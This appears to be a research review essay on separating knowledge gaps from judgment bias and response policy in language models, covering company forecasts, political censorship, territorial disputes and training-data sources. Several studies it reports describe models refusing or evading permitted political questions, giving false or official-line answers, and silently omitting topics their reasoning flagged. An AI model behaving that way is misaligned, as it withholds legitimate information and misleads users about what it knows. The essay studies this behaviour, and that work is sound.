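As the information explanation predicts, ChatGPT was relatively more optimistic about companies whose bad news appeared mainly in Chinese. When the bad-news gap was 1, its price forecasts exceeded DeepSeek's by about 3 RMB. Good news had the opposite effect:

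price difference = 4.43 − 5.12 × good-news gap

When all the good news was in Chinese, the predicted difference was 4.43 − 5.12 = −0.7 RMB, so ChatGPT became slightly more pessimistic than DeepSeek. This is evidence against a fixed bias toward Chinese companies, which would raise every forecast. The sign changes in a similar way in the illustrative equation, where a poorly informed model overrates the bad cases and underrates the good ones.

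The reversal occurs only for prices. For earnings, Cao and colleagues' estimates give a difference of 0.47 − 0.17 = +0.30 RMB when the missing news is good, so ChatGPT is still relatively optimistic, although they describe it as relatively pessimistic. For tone, neither kind of news gap had a clear effect. The news gap also explains much more of the difference in prices than in earnings or tone. For a company whose Chinese and American coverage was equally negative on balance, the price difference was 80% smaller than the original, the earnings difference 17% smaller, and the tone difference 5% smaller.

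It is also odd that ChatGPT's price forecasts were about 5.5 RMB lower at a good-news gap of 1 than at 0, while DeepSeek's barely varied with the gap. If DeepSeek had read good news that ChatGPT hadn't, we would expect DeepSeek to give higher forecasts for the companies concerned. The companies at 0 probably include many with no good news in either country, because the researchers set the gap to 0 in those cases. ChatGPT would have had no good news to learn from in either group, yet it gave the two groups very different forecasts. Other differences between the companies might explain this, but it isn't what we would most naturally expect from the information explanation.

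Chinese companies that also list in the United States are a further test, since they file documents in English and get more attention from American analysts. For these companies, the price difference was about 31% smaller and the earnings difference 55% smaller, but the difference in tone was only 3% smaller.

### Giving both models the Chinese news

In the central experiment, each prompt also included the abstracts of all Chinese articles about the company from June 2022 to June 2024. The differences in price and earnings forecasts then shrank enough that they could be due to chance. Nearly all the change came from ChatGPT, whose price forecasts dropped by about 3.2 RMB and earnings forecasts by 0.38. Giving the models five complete articles instead of the abstracts produced very similar results.

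The earnings result is convincing as a measurement because the remaining difference of 0.02 RMB is small and fairly precise. The price result is much less precise. The remaining difference is −0.80 RMB with a standard error of 0.77, which is compatible with values from about −2.5 to +0.9. ChatGPT's price estimates may now match DeepSeek's, or they may be about as pessimistic as they were optimistic before.

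The tone result is unclear because two analyses conflict. One gives a remaining difference of +0.01. The other, which compares answers with and without the news, implies a difference of about −0.28, which would make ChatGPT's descriptions far more negative than DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek's price forecasts changed by an average of 0.002 RMB. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepSeek already had the information. But even a model trained on all of those articles would probably not retain everything in them, so two years of news should have moved its forecasts at least a little. DeepSeek may instead have made hardly any use of the abstracts. The researchers could check by giving it invented news of a bankruptcy and seeing whether its forecast falls.

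ChatGPT's forecasts also fell by almost the same amount in every industry. The study calculates its standard errors from the variation between industries, and the standard error was 0.72 for the original price difference but only 0.06 for the fall. The remaining difference therefore varied between industries as much as the original had. If the news had supplied what ChatGPT was missing about each company, we would expect the forecasts to have changed most in the industries with large differences. The uniform fall looks more like ChatGPT lowered its forecasts in general because it was shown a lot of Chinese financial news.

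To help distinguish these possibilities, the researchers could, for example, run a control in which they give ChatGPT the same amount of news about a different company. If its forecasts still fell by 3 RMB, the content of the missing news could hardly be the reason.

### Why a vanishing difference doesn't settle the cause

Even a perfect result in this experiment would not distinguish a model that lacks facts from one that starts from a skewed expectation, because evidence can correct both.

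Suppose two models with no evaluative skew rate a Chinese company that deserves a 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. In the first case, both models expect an unknown Chinese company to deserve a 5.5, but one knows little about this company (w = 0.4) and the other knows a lot (w = 0.9). Their ratings are 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5.5 = 4.5 and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 3.25. In the second case, both models know the same amount about the company (w = 0.5), but one expects Chinese companies in general to deserve a 7 and the other expects a 4.5. Their ratings are 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 5 and 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 3.75.

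The difference is 1.25 in both cases. If we supply the full facts, both models give a 3 in both cases, and the difference disappears. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the optimistic model was missing more news or started with a rosier view of Chinese companies. Both are knowledge problems in the broad sense, but the disappearance of the difference doesn't establish the narrower claim that ChatGPT was optimistic because it had missed particular bad news.

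Giving models the same text can also make them agree for reasons unrelated to the original cause. *Fin-Bias* (2026), which tested both real and fake opinions, found that models' investment ratings moved towards an analyst's rating when the prompt included one. The supplied Chinese news had more negative articles than positive ones (14.6 against 12.3 per company), so it could have lowered the forecasts of any model that tends to follow the text in its prompt.

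For similar reasons, it's hard to accept Cao and colleagues' further inference that the Chinese news was probably missing altogether from ChatGPT's training data. They argue that if the model had weakly learned the news, its old beliefs would have partly counteracted the supplied news and preserved some of the difference, which instead disappeared. But weakly learned beliefs might do very little to counteract dozens of abstracts in the prompt.

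A closed-book test, in which the models can't search for answers, would be more direct. The slides for *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Wang, Cao and Yi, 2026) describe a company in Hubei that received a letter from China's securities regulator about improperly recorded revenue and misleading disclosures. The Chinese search engine Baidu returned many negative articles about the violations, while Google News returned one generic article that didn't mention them. This example shows unequal coverage, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT lacked this information. The researchers could ask both models about the letter, repeat this for several hundred similar events, and check whether ChatGPT's assessments are most optimistic for the companies whose bad news it can't recall.

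*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) already treats the cause as known. Citing an earlier version of the study, it says that the optimism about Chinese companies is due to asymmetries in the training data.

### What the invented companies rule out

The test with 100 invented companies best addresses the problem of a skewed starting expectation. Cao and colleagues gave the companies Chinese-sounding names and asked both models for the same forecasts and descriptions. Neither model could know anything about these companies, so w was 0 and the answers should have consisted only of the models' expectations and any skew.

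In the worked example, the models that differ only in knowledge would both rate an invented company at 5.5. The models with different expectations would rate it at 7 and 4.5, a difference of 2.5, twice the difference for the real company. A skewed expectation should therefore be easiest to see when the company is invented.

The real models showed no clear difference on any of the three outputs. One hundred companies is a small sample, but it seems large enough here. Within the margins of error, ChatGPT's price forecasts could be higher than DeepSeek's by up to about 0.4 RMB, its earnings forecasts by 0.26 RMB and its tone by 0.05, all well below the original differences. This is good evidence against the simplest alternative, that ChatGPT forecasts better results than DeepSeek for any company with a Chinese name. It is also good evidence against a response policy that such a name alone triggers.

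The test doesn't rule out an expectation that depends on ChatGPT recognising the company. ChatGPT may know just enough about a real firm to identify it as, say, an established battery maker, and may be too optimistic about Chinese battery makers. An invented name wouldn't lead ChatGPT to apply that belief.

Zhang also asks how the models can produce meaningful forecasts for companies they know nothing about, and whether this suggests that forecasts may not depend on company information at all. One answer is that the forecasts don't need to be meaningful, because their purpose is to reveal what a model falls back on. But if both models give a typical share price whenever they don't recognise a name, they will agree even if they would assess Chinese businesses differently. A stronger test would give each invented company a short profile with its industry, size and profits, so that the models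 have something to judge.

Zhang also asks how invented companies can have the financial data used in the statistical analysis. According to the slides, Wang and colleagues replaced the names of 100 companies in their sample with made-up ones, so the data belong to the real companies.

### Mandarin prompts and web search

The remaining tests concern how ChatGPT's answers are elicited. Writing the prompt in Mandarin reduced the differences by 30 to 38%, but most of the optimism remained, so Cao and colleagues conclude that English wording doesn't explain the main result. The reduction is ambiguous because a Mandarin prompt might change how ChatGPT answers or help it recall things it learned from Chinese text.

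A clear difference also remained with ChatGPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, and again when the forecasts were for 12 months ahead. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one prompt or one version of ChatGPT.

Allowing web search cut the difference by 78% for prices, 74% for earnings and 44% for tone. Cao and colleagues see this as support for the information explanation, and suggest that some of the difference remained because search returns less relevant material than the news they had selected. But OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, when the share prices of December 31, 2024 were already public, so a model with web access could have looked up the answer, or at least a recent price. Either would bring the two models' forecasts closer together even if neither model read any of the missing news. This is less of a problem for tone, which has no published answer to look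 up, and search reduced the difference in tone the least.

### Two models on one country

Zhang describes the evidence as convincing overall, but one of his objections is especially important for comparing countries. Cao and colleagues' main comparison has two models assess the same Chinese companies, whereas research on home bias usually looks at how the same investor treats domestic and foreign assets. The closest equivalent would be to ask one model about both Chinese and American companies.

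An advantage of their comparison is that both models forecast the same share prices, so differences between the companies can't explain the result. An evaluator who compares one model's forecasts for two countries has to allow for real differences in performance between Chinese and American companies.

But the main comparison can't show that ChatGPT treats China more favourably than the United States, because ChatGPT might be more optimistic than DeepSeek about all companies. That is unlikely, since the two models gave similar forecasts for 5,844 American companies. Together, the results show that ChatGPT is more optimistic about Chinese companies, relative to American ones, than DeepSeek is. ChatGPT could be too optimistic about Chinese companies, or DeepSeek could be too pessimistic. The actual share prices suggest that ChatGPT is too optimistic, because its average forecast was about 14%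 too high and DeepSeek's was only about 1% too high. To complete the comparison, the researchers would need to report whether ChatGPT's forecasts for American companies were also too high.

Zhang also questions what the news gap measures. The Chinese and American press may cover different companies, report different facts about the same company, or interpret the same facts differently. The first two differences would leave a model without some of the facts. But if American papers describe a factory closure as a sensible restructuring and Chinese papers describe the same closure as a failure, ChatGPT could have all the facts and still learn a more favorable judgment. Counts of positive and negative articles combine all three differences.

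His alternative explanation is that DeepSeek has had more contact with Chinese users, which may have calibrated its answers about Chinese companies. The models would then differ in how they were adjusted after pretraining. The invented companies are evidence against an effect on every Chinese name, but the effect might be limited to companies that users often ask about.

ChatGPT may also have information that DeepSeek lacks, for example about an investigation by American regulators. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of One Price*, Da, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that investors in mainland China often can't see foreign reports about Chinese companies with large overseas businesses, and that censorship also restricts negative news at home. When they asked about the overseas difficulties of the shipping company COSCO, the first page of Baidu results contained five positive stories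 and four negative ones. The chatbot Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew on English-language websites and highlighted the difficulties.

For companies like COSCO, then, bad news may be more common in English than in Chinese. Supplying only the Chinese news would make the two models' information more similar without making it complete, and might push a well-informed model towards too favourable a view. A fairer experiment would supply both countries' news.

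Finally, Zhang asks whether the result would hold for other American and Chinese models and for forecasts made at other dates. The study used more than one American model but only one Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, so a peculiarity of DeepSeek could explain part of the pattern.

### Balanced arguments

An evaluator can also supply arguments that cancel out and see which way the model leans. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, did this for 427 large American companies. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented equal numbers of reasons to buy and sell each share. Every reason to buy predicted a 5% rise and every reason to sell predicted a 5% fall. Six models then chose between buying and selling ten times per company, with the arguments in random order. The preference score was:

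preference = |buy decisions − sell decisions| / 10

Eight decisions to buy and two to sell give a score of 0.6. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 had the strongest preferences, with scores of 0.63 to 0.96 across industries, while GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48. A model that decided by coin toss would average about 0.25, because ten tosses rarely split evenly.

Lee and colleagues interpret any preference that remains after balancing the arguments as the model's own. But balanced arguments can still leave out relevant facts. They give the model no reason to change its mind in either direction, so its decision depends on what it already had, including knowledge. A model that remembers years of strong profits at a company has a sensible reason to favour buying when the arguments are balanced.

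DeepSeek-V3's average score was 0.86 for the largest quarter of the companies and 0.67 for the smallest. Lee and colleagues attribute such differences to the larger amount of training data about big companies, which gives models firmer prior beliefs about them. By that explanation, unequal knowledge is at least part of the cause of what they call a preference. The score also ignores direction, so a model that always sold the largest companies would get a 1. DeepSeek-V3 was therefore more consistent about large companies but didn't necessarily favour them.

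They next tested how firmly the models held these views. When the prompt contained only arguments against a model's preference, all six models reversed their decisions almost every time. When it also contained some supporting arguments, the models reversed far less often, even though the opposing arguments always outnumbered the supporting ones. In a related test of investment styles, most models reversed less than 60% of the time when the opposing arguments predicted a price change of 15% and the supporting ones a change of 5%.

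These results complicate the interpretation of the experiment with Chinese news. If one-sided evidence can overturn a model's view of a famous American company, it could presumably also overturn a skewed view of an obscure Chinese one. The Chinese news was mixed, so the comparison is imperfect, but an evaluator who supplies facts should check how the result depends on the balance of good and bad news. Lee and colleagues also warn that their method suits reasoning models poorly, because they can simply add up the stated percentages.

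The study doesn't compare countries, but its method could be adapted to do so. An evaluator could invent two companies, give them identical profiles and balanced arguments, and place one in China and the other in the United States. The model would have learned nothing in training about either company that could sway its choice, although it could still draw on what it learned about doing business in each country.

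Asking for the model's estimate separately from its recommendation would also help. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* found that irrelevant cues changed models' investment advice even though their probability estimates stayed close to the correct ones. If a model gives both invented companies the same chance of making a profit but recommends only the American one, missing facts about the companies' prospects probably don't explain the difference.

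## Comparing languages and developers

Cao and colleagues compared developers by testing ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and compared languages by repeating their prompts in Mandarin. Evaluators use the same two comparisons to study political answers.

An evaluator who asks one model the same question in Chinese and in English keeps the model's training constant. But people write about different things in the two languages and describe the same events differently, so the model draws on somewhat different text for each version. An evaluator can also give models from two developers an identically worded question, but the models may differ in both training text and response policy.

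Combining the two comparisons means asking every model the same questions in every language. Suppose a Chinese model gives a poor answer about a protest that the Chinese government censors. The table shows what results to expect from each of four possible causes.

| Cause | Chinese model, if asked in English instead | American model, asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-language text rarely mentions the protest | Answers better | Also answers poorly |
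| The Chinese developer removed the subject from its training text in all languages | Still answers poorly | Answers well |
| The Chinese developer trained the model to avoid the subject in all languages | Still answers poorly | Answers well |
| The Chinese developer trained the model to avoid the subject only in Chinese | Answers better | Answers well |

The design can separate the first and last causes from the rest. It can't separate the middle two from each other, even though one is a knowledge gap and the other is a response policy. To tell those two apart, the evaluator has to look at how the model fails or find another way to show that the model has the information.

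The predictions are also less clear in practice because models carry some facts from one language to another. An American model may correctly answer a question in Chinese using what it learned from English text.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu used this design with nine models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Four were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and an uncensored version of Llama 2). The 145 questions covered subjects that censors had suppressed on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. Pan and Xu asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations, though they got fewer from Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese.

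In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger.

These results count against the first cause in the table. If the problem were only that Chinese-language text leaves out sensitive subjects, American models should have struggled with the Chinese questions too, and Chinese models should have recovered most of their answers in English.

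Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and China's Charity Law. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much narrower on these. The answers were also similar in length, except GPT-4o's, which were longer. So the Chinese models weren't just less capable or more cautious in general.

Text selectively missing from the training data could still explain part of the result. To confirm that the 30 subjects were less sensitive, Pan and Xu checked that information about them was available on Baidu, which is censored. A model could therefore also have learned a lot about these subjects from Chinese websites. The gap would be narrower on these questions whether it came from missing text or from a policy of refusing.

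A Chinese developer may have filtered its English training text as well. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to ensure their training data is lawful, and the regulator later reported that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources".

The high refusal rate is better evidence of policy, because a model that lacks a fact often makes up an answer instead of refusing. But Pan and Xu identified refusals by searching short replies for phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know", so some of the refusals may have reflected a lack of knowledge.

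The comparison between languages is imperfect too, because the questions don't always match. Pan and Xu ask in Chinese about China's "internet commentators" and in English about the "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for people who post in support of the government. They ask in Chinese about the "June Fourth incident" and in English about the "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre". If the blunter English wording made refusals more likely, the real effect of language is larger than it appears.

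Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which came out before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least of the four Chinese models. That fits the regulatory explanation, but they note that its academic origins might also be the reason. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

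### When withheld knowledge looks like ignorance

Some models gave false answers instead of refusing. When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

A knowledge test would mark this answer as wrong, and an evaluator might conclude that the model had never learned who Liu was. But Pan and Xu's question introduced him as a Nobel Peace Prize winner, so the model also failed to use information in the prompt. That makes withholding a plausible but not certain explanation. Pan and Xu acknowledge that completely inaccurate answers can also come from sparse training data, and a weak model from 2023 could easily have invented a biography.

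Other answers look more clearly evasive. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China indicated that he was a democracy activist. Another answer, to a question about internet censorship, said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law and left out the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites.

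The best way to tell unequal knowledge from unequal judgment is to get the missing fact from the same model in another way. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) did this by changing the language. It found that the Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 of the paper's politically sensitive questions accurately and in detail in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, the model refused to answer about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Six of the eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked in Chinese.

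GLM-Z1 clearly had the information, so its refusals in Chinese weren't due to a knowledge gap. Failure in both languages is harder to interpret, because the model may either lack the fact or have a policy that applies in both.

### Newer models and evasive answers

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. They first compared how often the models refused harmful political requests and equally harmful non-political ones. The additional refusal rate for political requests was 18.4 percentage points higher among the four Chinese models than among the four American ones.

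That difference could easily be due to chance. The eight models can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and about a quarter of those produce a difference at least as large. Comparisons between developers can also depend heavily on which models represent each country. When Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference fell to −0.9 points.

Changing only the country within each request gave much clearer results. For example, Kimi gave detailed help with organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the cities were Chinese. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of English requests about political activity in China, compared with 24.0% of the same requests when set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% when set in fictional places. The similar rates for foreign and fictional places suggest that the models were reacting to China in particular.

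The American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 22.9% of requests about China and almost none of the others. A policy that singles out China therefore isn't unique to Chinese developers. The reasons may differ, since a developer could also worry that helping someone organise a petition in China would put that person at risk.

For the Chinese models, the gap between requests about China and about a foreign democracy was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. The models were also more evasive in Chinese, which may have made them look more even-handed than they were. They pointed users to official channels or gave heavily qualified help in 23% of Chinese answers, compared with 2% of English ones. Counting these answers as unhelpful widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English.

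Pan and Xu found a smaller effect of language, but counting short refusals would have understated the difference between the languages if their Chinese models were similarly more evasive in Chinese.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models misunderstood the requests. The Chinese models had refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without mobilising anyone, so the researchers asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. One model, Doubao, refused some of this task too. The other three correctly classified 95.2% of the criticism as not involving mobilisation, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their refusals.

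### Territorial disputes

The language of a question can also signal who is asking, which affects answers even if the model recalls the same facts in every language. An early study of disputed territories shows this.

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduces BorderLines, a set of 726 questions in 49 languages about which country each of 251 territories belongs to. The questions about each territory are asked in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. For Ceuta, a Spanish city that Morocco claims, the languages are Spanish, Arabic and English.

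For the 161 territories with a known controller, they measured how much the answer depended on language:

language bias = (C − N) / N

C is how often the model names the controlling country when asked in that country's language, and N is how often it does so in the languages of the other claimants. A model that gives the same answers in every language scores zero. GPT-4 named the controlling country 76.9% of the time in that country's language and 63.2% in the others, so its score was (76.9 − 63.2)/63.2, or about 22%.

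Li and colleagues then told GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper, and the score fell to 10%. When they told it to answer as a citizen of the country whose language they were using, the score rose to 34%. Neither instruction added facts about the territories, so a large part of the original difference probably didn't come from missing information.

For example, when asked about Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, GPT-4 originally answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian. In the role of a peacekeeper, it answered "Ukraine" in both languages. Its original Russian answer also mentioned that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian, so it had the relevant fact.

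The question "Is Crimea a territory of Russia or Ukraine?" is also ambiguous, since it can mean who controls Crimea or who has the legal right to it. The two answers may therefore reflect different readings, and an evaluator who wants to measure knowledge should ask about control and legal status separately.

### Facts and disputes in East Asia

Kim and Kim tested models from Korea (Bllossom), China (Qwen1.5), Japan (Rakuten) and the United States (Llama 3 and GPT-4). They asked each model 70 factual questions and questions about four historical or territorial disputes, all in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English.

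On the factual questions, the language usually mattered more than the developer. For example, human graders found that 56% of Qwen's answers to English questions were correct for the United States and only 9% for China.

But these questions were about facts of "your country", such as its dialling code or the first article of its constitution. A model has no country, so it has to guess which one the user means, and the language is a sensible clue. The results show which country a model assumes, but little about whether it has more knowledge of one country than another.

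Kim and Kim conclude that the developer's country mattered more in the disputes, especially for the Korean and Chinese models. Their published answers support this much better for the Korean model than for the Chinese one. On the three disputes involving Korea, Bllossom, the Korean model, took Korea's side in 31 of 48 answers and the other side in six, with the rest neutral or unusable. On the two disputes involving China, Qwen, the Chinese model, took China's side in 14 of 32 answers and the other side in 11.

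Qwen's answers also varied with the language. It sided with China in six of eight answers in Korean, five of eight in Chinese and none of eight in English. Neither a bias toward the developer's country nor a bias toward the side associated with the user's language explains this pattern well. With eight answers per language, the pattern may just be noise.

### Advice in six languages

In *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet as advisers on universities, relocation and travel. Each prompt gave a model three options to score out of 10. In one example, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing a 7 when prompted in English and a 10 when prompted in Chinese.

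Raw scores like these are hard to compare because a model may give higher marks in general in one language. The study therefore subtracts each language's average score. Universities in one country may also deserve higher marks than those in another, so it measures local bias by subtracting the country's own average:

local bias = country's mean score in its own language − country's mean score across all languages

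Suppose American universities score 1 point above average both in English and across all languages. Their local bias is zero, even though the model rates them highly. If Chinese universities score 0.6 points above average in Chinese but only 0.1 across all languages, their local bias is 0.5.

When the models reasoned step by step, GPT-4's local bias was close to zero for the United States (0.01) and Britain (−0.03), but 0.52 for China and 0.33 for South Korea. Without that reasoning, GPT-4's bias barely changed for China (0.54), rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for Japan, and fell to 0.09 for South Korea. GPT-3.5's bias for China fell from 0.68 to 0.19.

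Averaged over the nine countries, all three models showed slightly more bias with reasoning than without it. The average was 0.34 instead of 0.26 for GPT-3.5, and 0.19 instead of 0.16 for the other two. These differences are small and have no margins of error, so they don't show that reasoning generally increases bias, but there is also no sign that it removes it.

It's also unclear how much of this is bias. A student who writes in Korean can probably study in Korean, so a Korean university may suit that student better. A fairer test would state the student's nationality and languages in every prompt. If Korean universities still scored higher when the prompt was in Korean, good advice would be an unlikely explanation.

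### One war in 112 languages

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) used far more languages. It asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement blamed the full-scale war on NATO's expansion, and the pro-Ukrainian statement blamed it on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. The overall score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100.

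The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin matched languages to countries and found that the scores leaned more towards Ukraine for countries that gave it more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors).

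The three models ordered the countries similarly, so one company's response policy is unlikely to explain the pattern. Chupilkin suggests that competing accounts of the war spread through text in different languages and then entered the training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, also reports that Claude Opus and GPT-4o answered more favourably to Beijing when prompted in Chinese instead of English. But all these models come from American developers, who may have trained them in similar ways.

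Poor knowledge of a language could also produce some of the pattern. A model that barely understands Sango might agree about equally with both sides, which would move its score towards zero. In this study, a score closer to zero counts as leaning more towards Russia. This can't be the whole explanation, because models presumably understand Russian and Mandarin well. An evaluator could measure the effect by adding pairs of statements in each language, one plainly true and one plainly false. If the models distinguished these less well in Sango, poor understanding would account for part of the apparent lean.

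### Do models favour their developers' countries?

Whether a model appears to favour its home country depends partly on whether the evaluator compares countries within one model or across different models. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral rate six world leaders and several countries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek consistently rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi Jinping, and it rated Taiwan and Japan above China, so it didn't favour its home country in the within-model comparison. But it rated Xi and China more favourably than the other three models did. Mistral, which is French, didn't rate Macron higher than the others did.

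Both results can be true if all four models learned from text that was critical of China and something made DeepSeek less critical than the rest. As with the company forecasts, the difference between the models doesn't show which one is closest to a fair rating.

DeepSeek rated Xi more favourably in Chinese, especially in the simplified characters that mainland China uses. Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use traditional characters, so text in the two scripts probably comes from different places, even though the language is almost the same. This suggests that the training text explains the difference in ratings, although a developer could also train a model to respond differently to simplified characters.

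DeepSeek also showed signs of a response policy. The reasoning it wrote before rating Xi routinely mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, which were then absent from the final answer. Such text isn't always a reliable account of how a model reaches its answer, but it shows that the model could bring up the subjects it left out.

Other tests give mixed evidence of home favouritism. *PowerBench* found that geopolitical bias across 24 models did not follow the developer's country. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gave models conflicting information in different languages and found some evidence that they favour the dominant language of the place they come from. However, models from both East and West also tended to favour Chinese and disfavour Russian.

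In Bladon and Bent's tests of disputes between countries, post-training moved six of seven models in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. Six out of seven could be chance. The exception was Yi, a Chinese model that moved away from China. Preferences between invented countries gave some further evidence, because unequal knowledge can't explain them. Qwen most favoured Zhaodong, which has a Chinese-sounding name, and least favoured Bretherland, which sounds English, while Mistral did roughly the opposite.

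Bladon and Bent also ran the base models in several languages, which helps separate the effects of language and post-training. All seven base models moved somewhat towards China when the prompts were in Chinese. Five of the seven post-trained versions did too, but on average the change wasn't clearly larger than in the base models. So at least part of the language effect seems to exist before post-training.

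The preference may also come from the translations. Bladon and Bent had Claude write the Chinese scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which could have made China look better. Mistral, the only French model, disfavoured France in English but favoured it in French, where the scenarios followed the style of the news agency AFP. To test this, an evaluator could give the models translations of each scenario in several styles and see whether the preference changes.

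## Tracing differences to the training data

The part of the language effect that exists before post-training probably comes from the text that models learn from. Researchers can test this by examining that text, but the developers of ChatGPT and Claude keep their training data secret, so researchers mostly study open collections. Many of these draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is one of the largest sources of training text.

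### How much text there is

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the share of Common Crawl's pages in each of 30 languages. The table compares some of these shares with each language's share of the world's speakers, which is taken from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026).

| Language | Share of web pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Pages relative to speakers |
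|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.72 | 1.5 | 3.81 |
| German | 5.98 | 1.6 | 3.74 |
| English | 41.06 | 18.5 | 2.22 |
| Spanish | 4.66 | 6.8 | 0.69 |
| Chinese | 4.99 | 14.3 | 0.35 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 4.1 | 0.16 |

German has more than 20 times as many pages per speaker in Common Crawl as Arabic. Nepali accounts for 0.053% of pages, while Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, account for about 0.0001% each. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English.

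These shares affect how well models handle a language. Burkert and colleagues found that translation quality closely followed the logarithm of a language's share (a correlation of 0.86), although the gap is narrowing with newer models. But the shares are a crude measure of content. Common Crawl counts each page once, under the main language its software detects, so a one-line shop listing counts as much as a long court ruling.

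Common Crawl also sorts pages by the continent of their web domain, so a page on Kenya's .ke domain counts as African. In 2026, 29.7% of pages had European domains, 8.9% Asian, 3.0% South American and 0.6% African. Another 45% had .com or .net domains, which could be from any continent. A Nairobi newspaper with a .com address doesn't count towards Africa's 0.6%, so Africa's real share is probably higher.

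Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) report in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* that organisations in Africa and South America created less than 0.2% of the text in the audited datasets, while organisations in North America and Europe created 93%. These percentages are based on the headquarters of the organisation that released each dataset, not on where the text came from or what it was about. If a Californian university collected Brazilian news articles, the articles would count as North American.

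The text part of the audit also covered only post-training datasets, so it is better evidence of who shapes models' responses than of which facts they learn in pretraining. By 2024, text written by models was the fifth-largest source in these datasets, and most of the top models used to write it were OpenAI's. Developers in different countries may therefore be passing on some of the same response policies.

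### About a country, in its language, or from inside it

Suppose China's state news agency, Xinhua, publishes an article in English about an election in Kenya. The article would count toward Kenya in a tally by country mentioned, toward English in a tally by language, and toward China in a tally by country of origin.

Of the three counts, the number of times a country is mentioned probably has the most effect on how much a model can recall about it, and may be why recall of news events rises with GDP. The amount of text in a language affects what a model draws on when someone asks in that language. Where the text comes from affects whose view of events the model learns.

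The number of articles in a country's language can be a poor estimate of the number published there. *Infini-News* (2026) indexes 1.36 billion news articles that Common Crawl has collected since 2016. About 88 million are in Russian, but only 48 million come from sites with Russia's .ru domain. The rest of the Russian text must come from other countries, such as Kazakhstan, or from Russian outlets that use other domains. A language's share also varies with the type of text. Chinese accounts for about 5% of web pages but only 1% of these news articles.

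Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched two open training collections, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, for state media articles and measured where they came from. Their definition of state media includes both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose content a government controls, such as Russia's RT. They found 118 million articles.

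In 2025, state media made up only 0.2% of pages in English and Chinese and 1.0% in Russian, but 7.8% in Belarusian, 8.3% in Turkmen and 17.8% in Uyghur. A high share doesn't necessarily mean slanted text. Independent broadcasters produced all of the state media in Norwegian Nynorsk, where the share was 7.7%, while controlled outlets produced about 60% of it in Belarusian.

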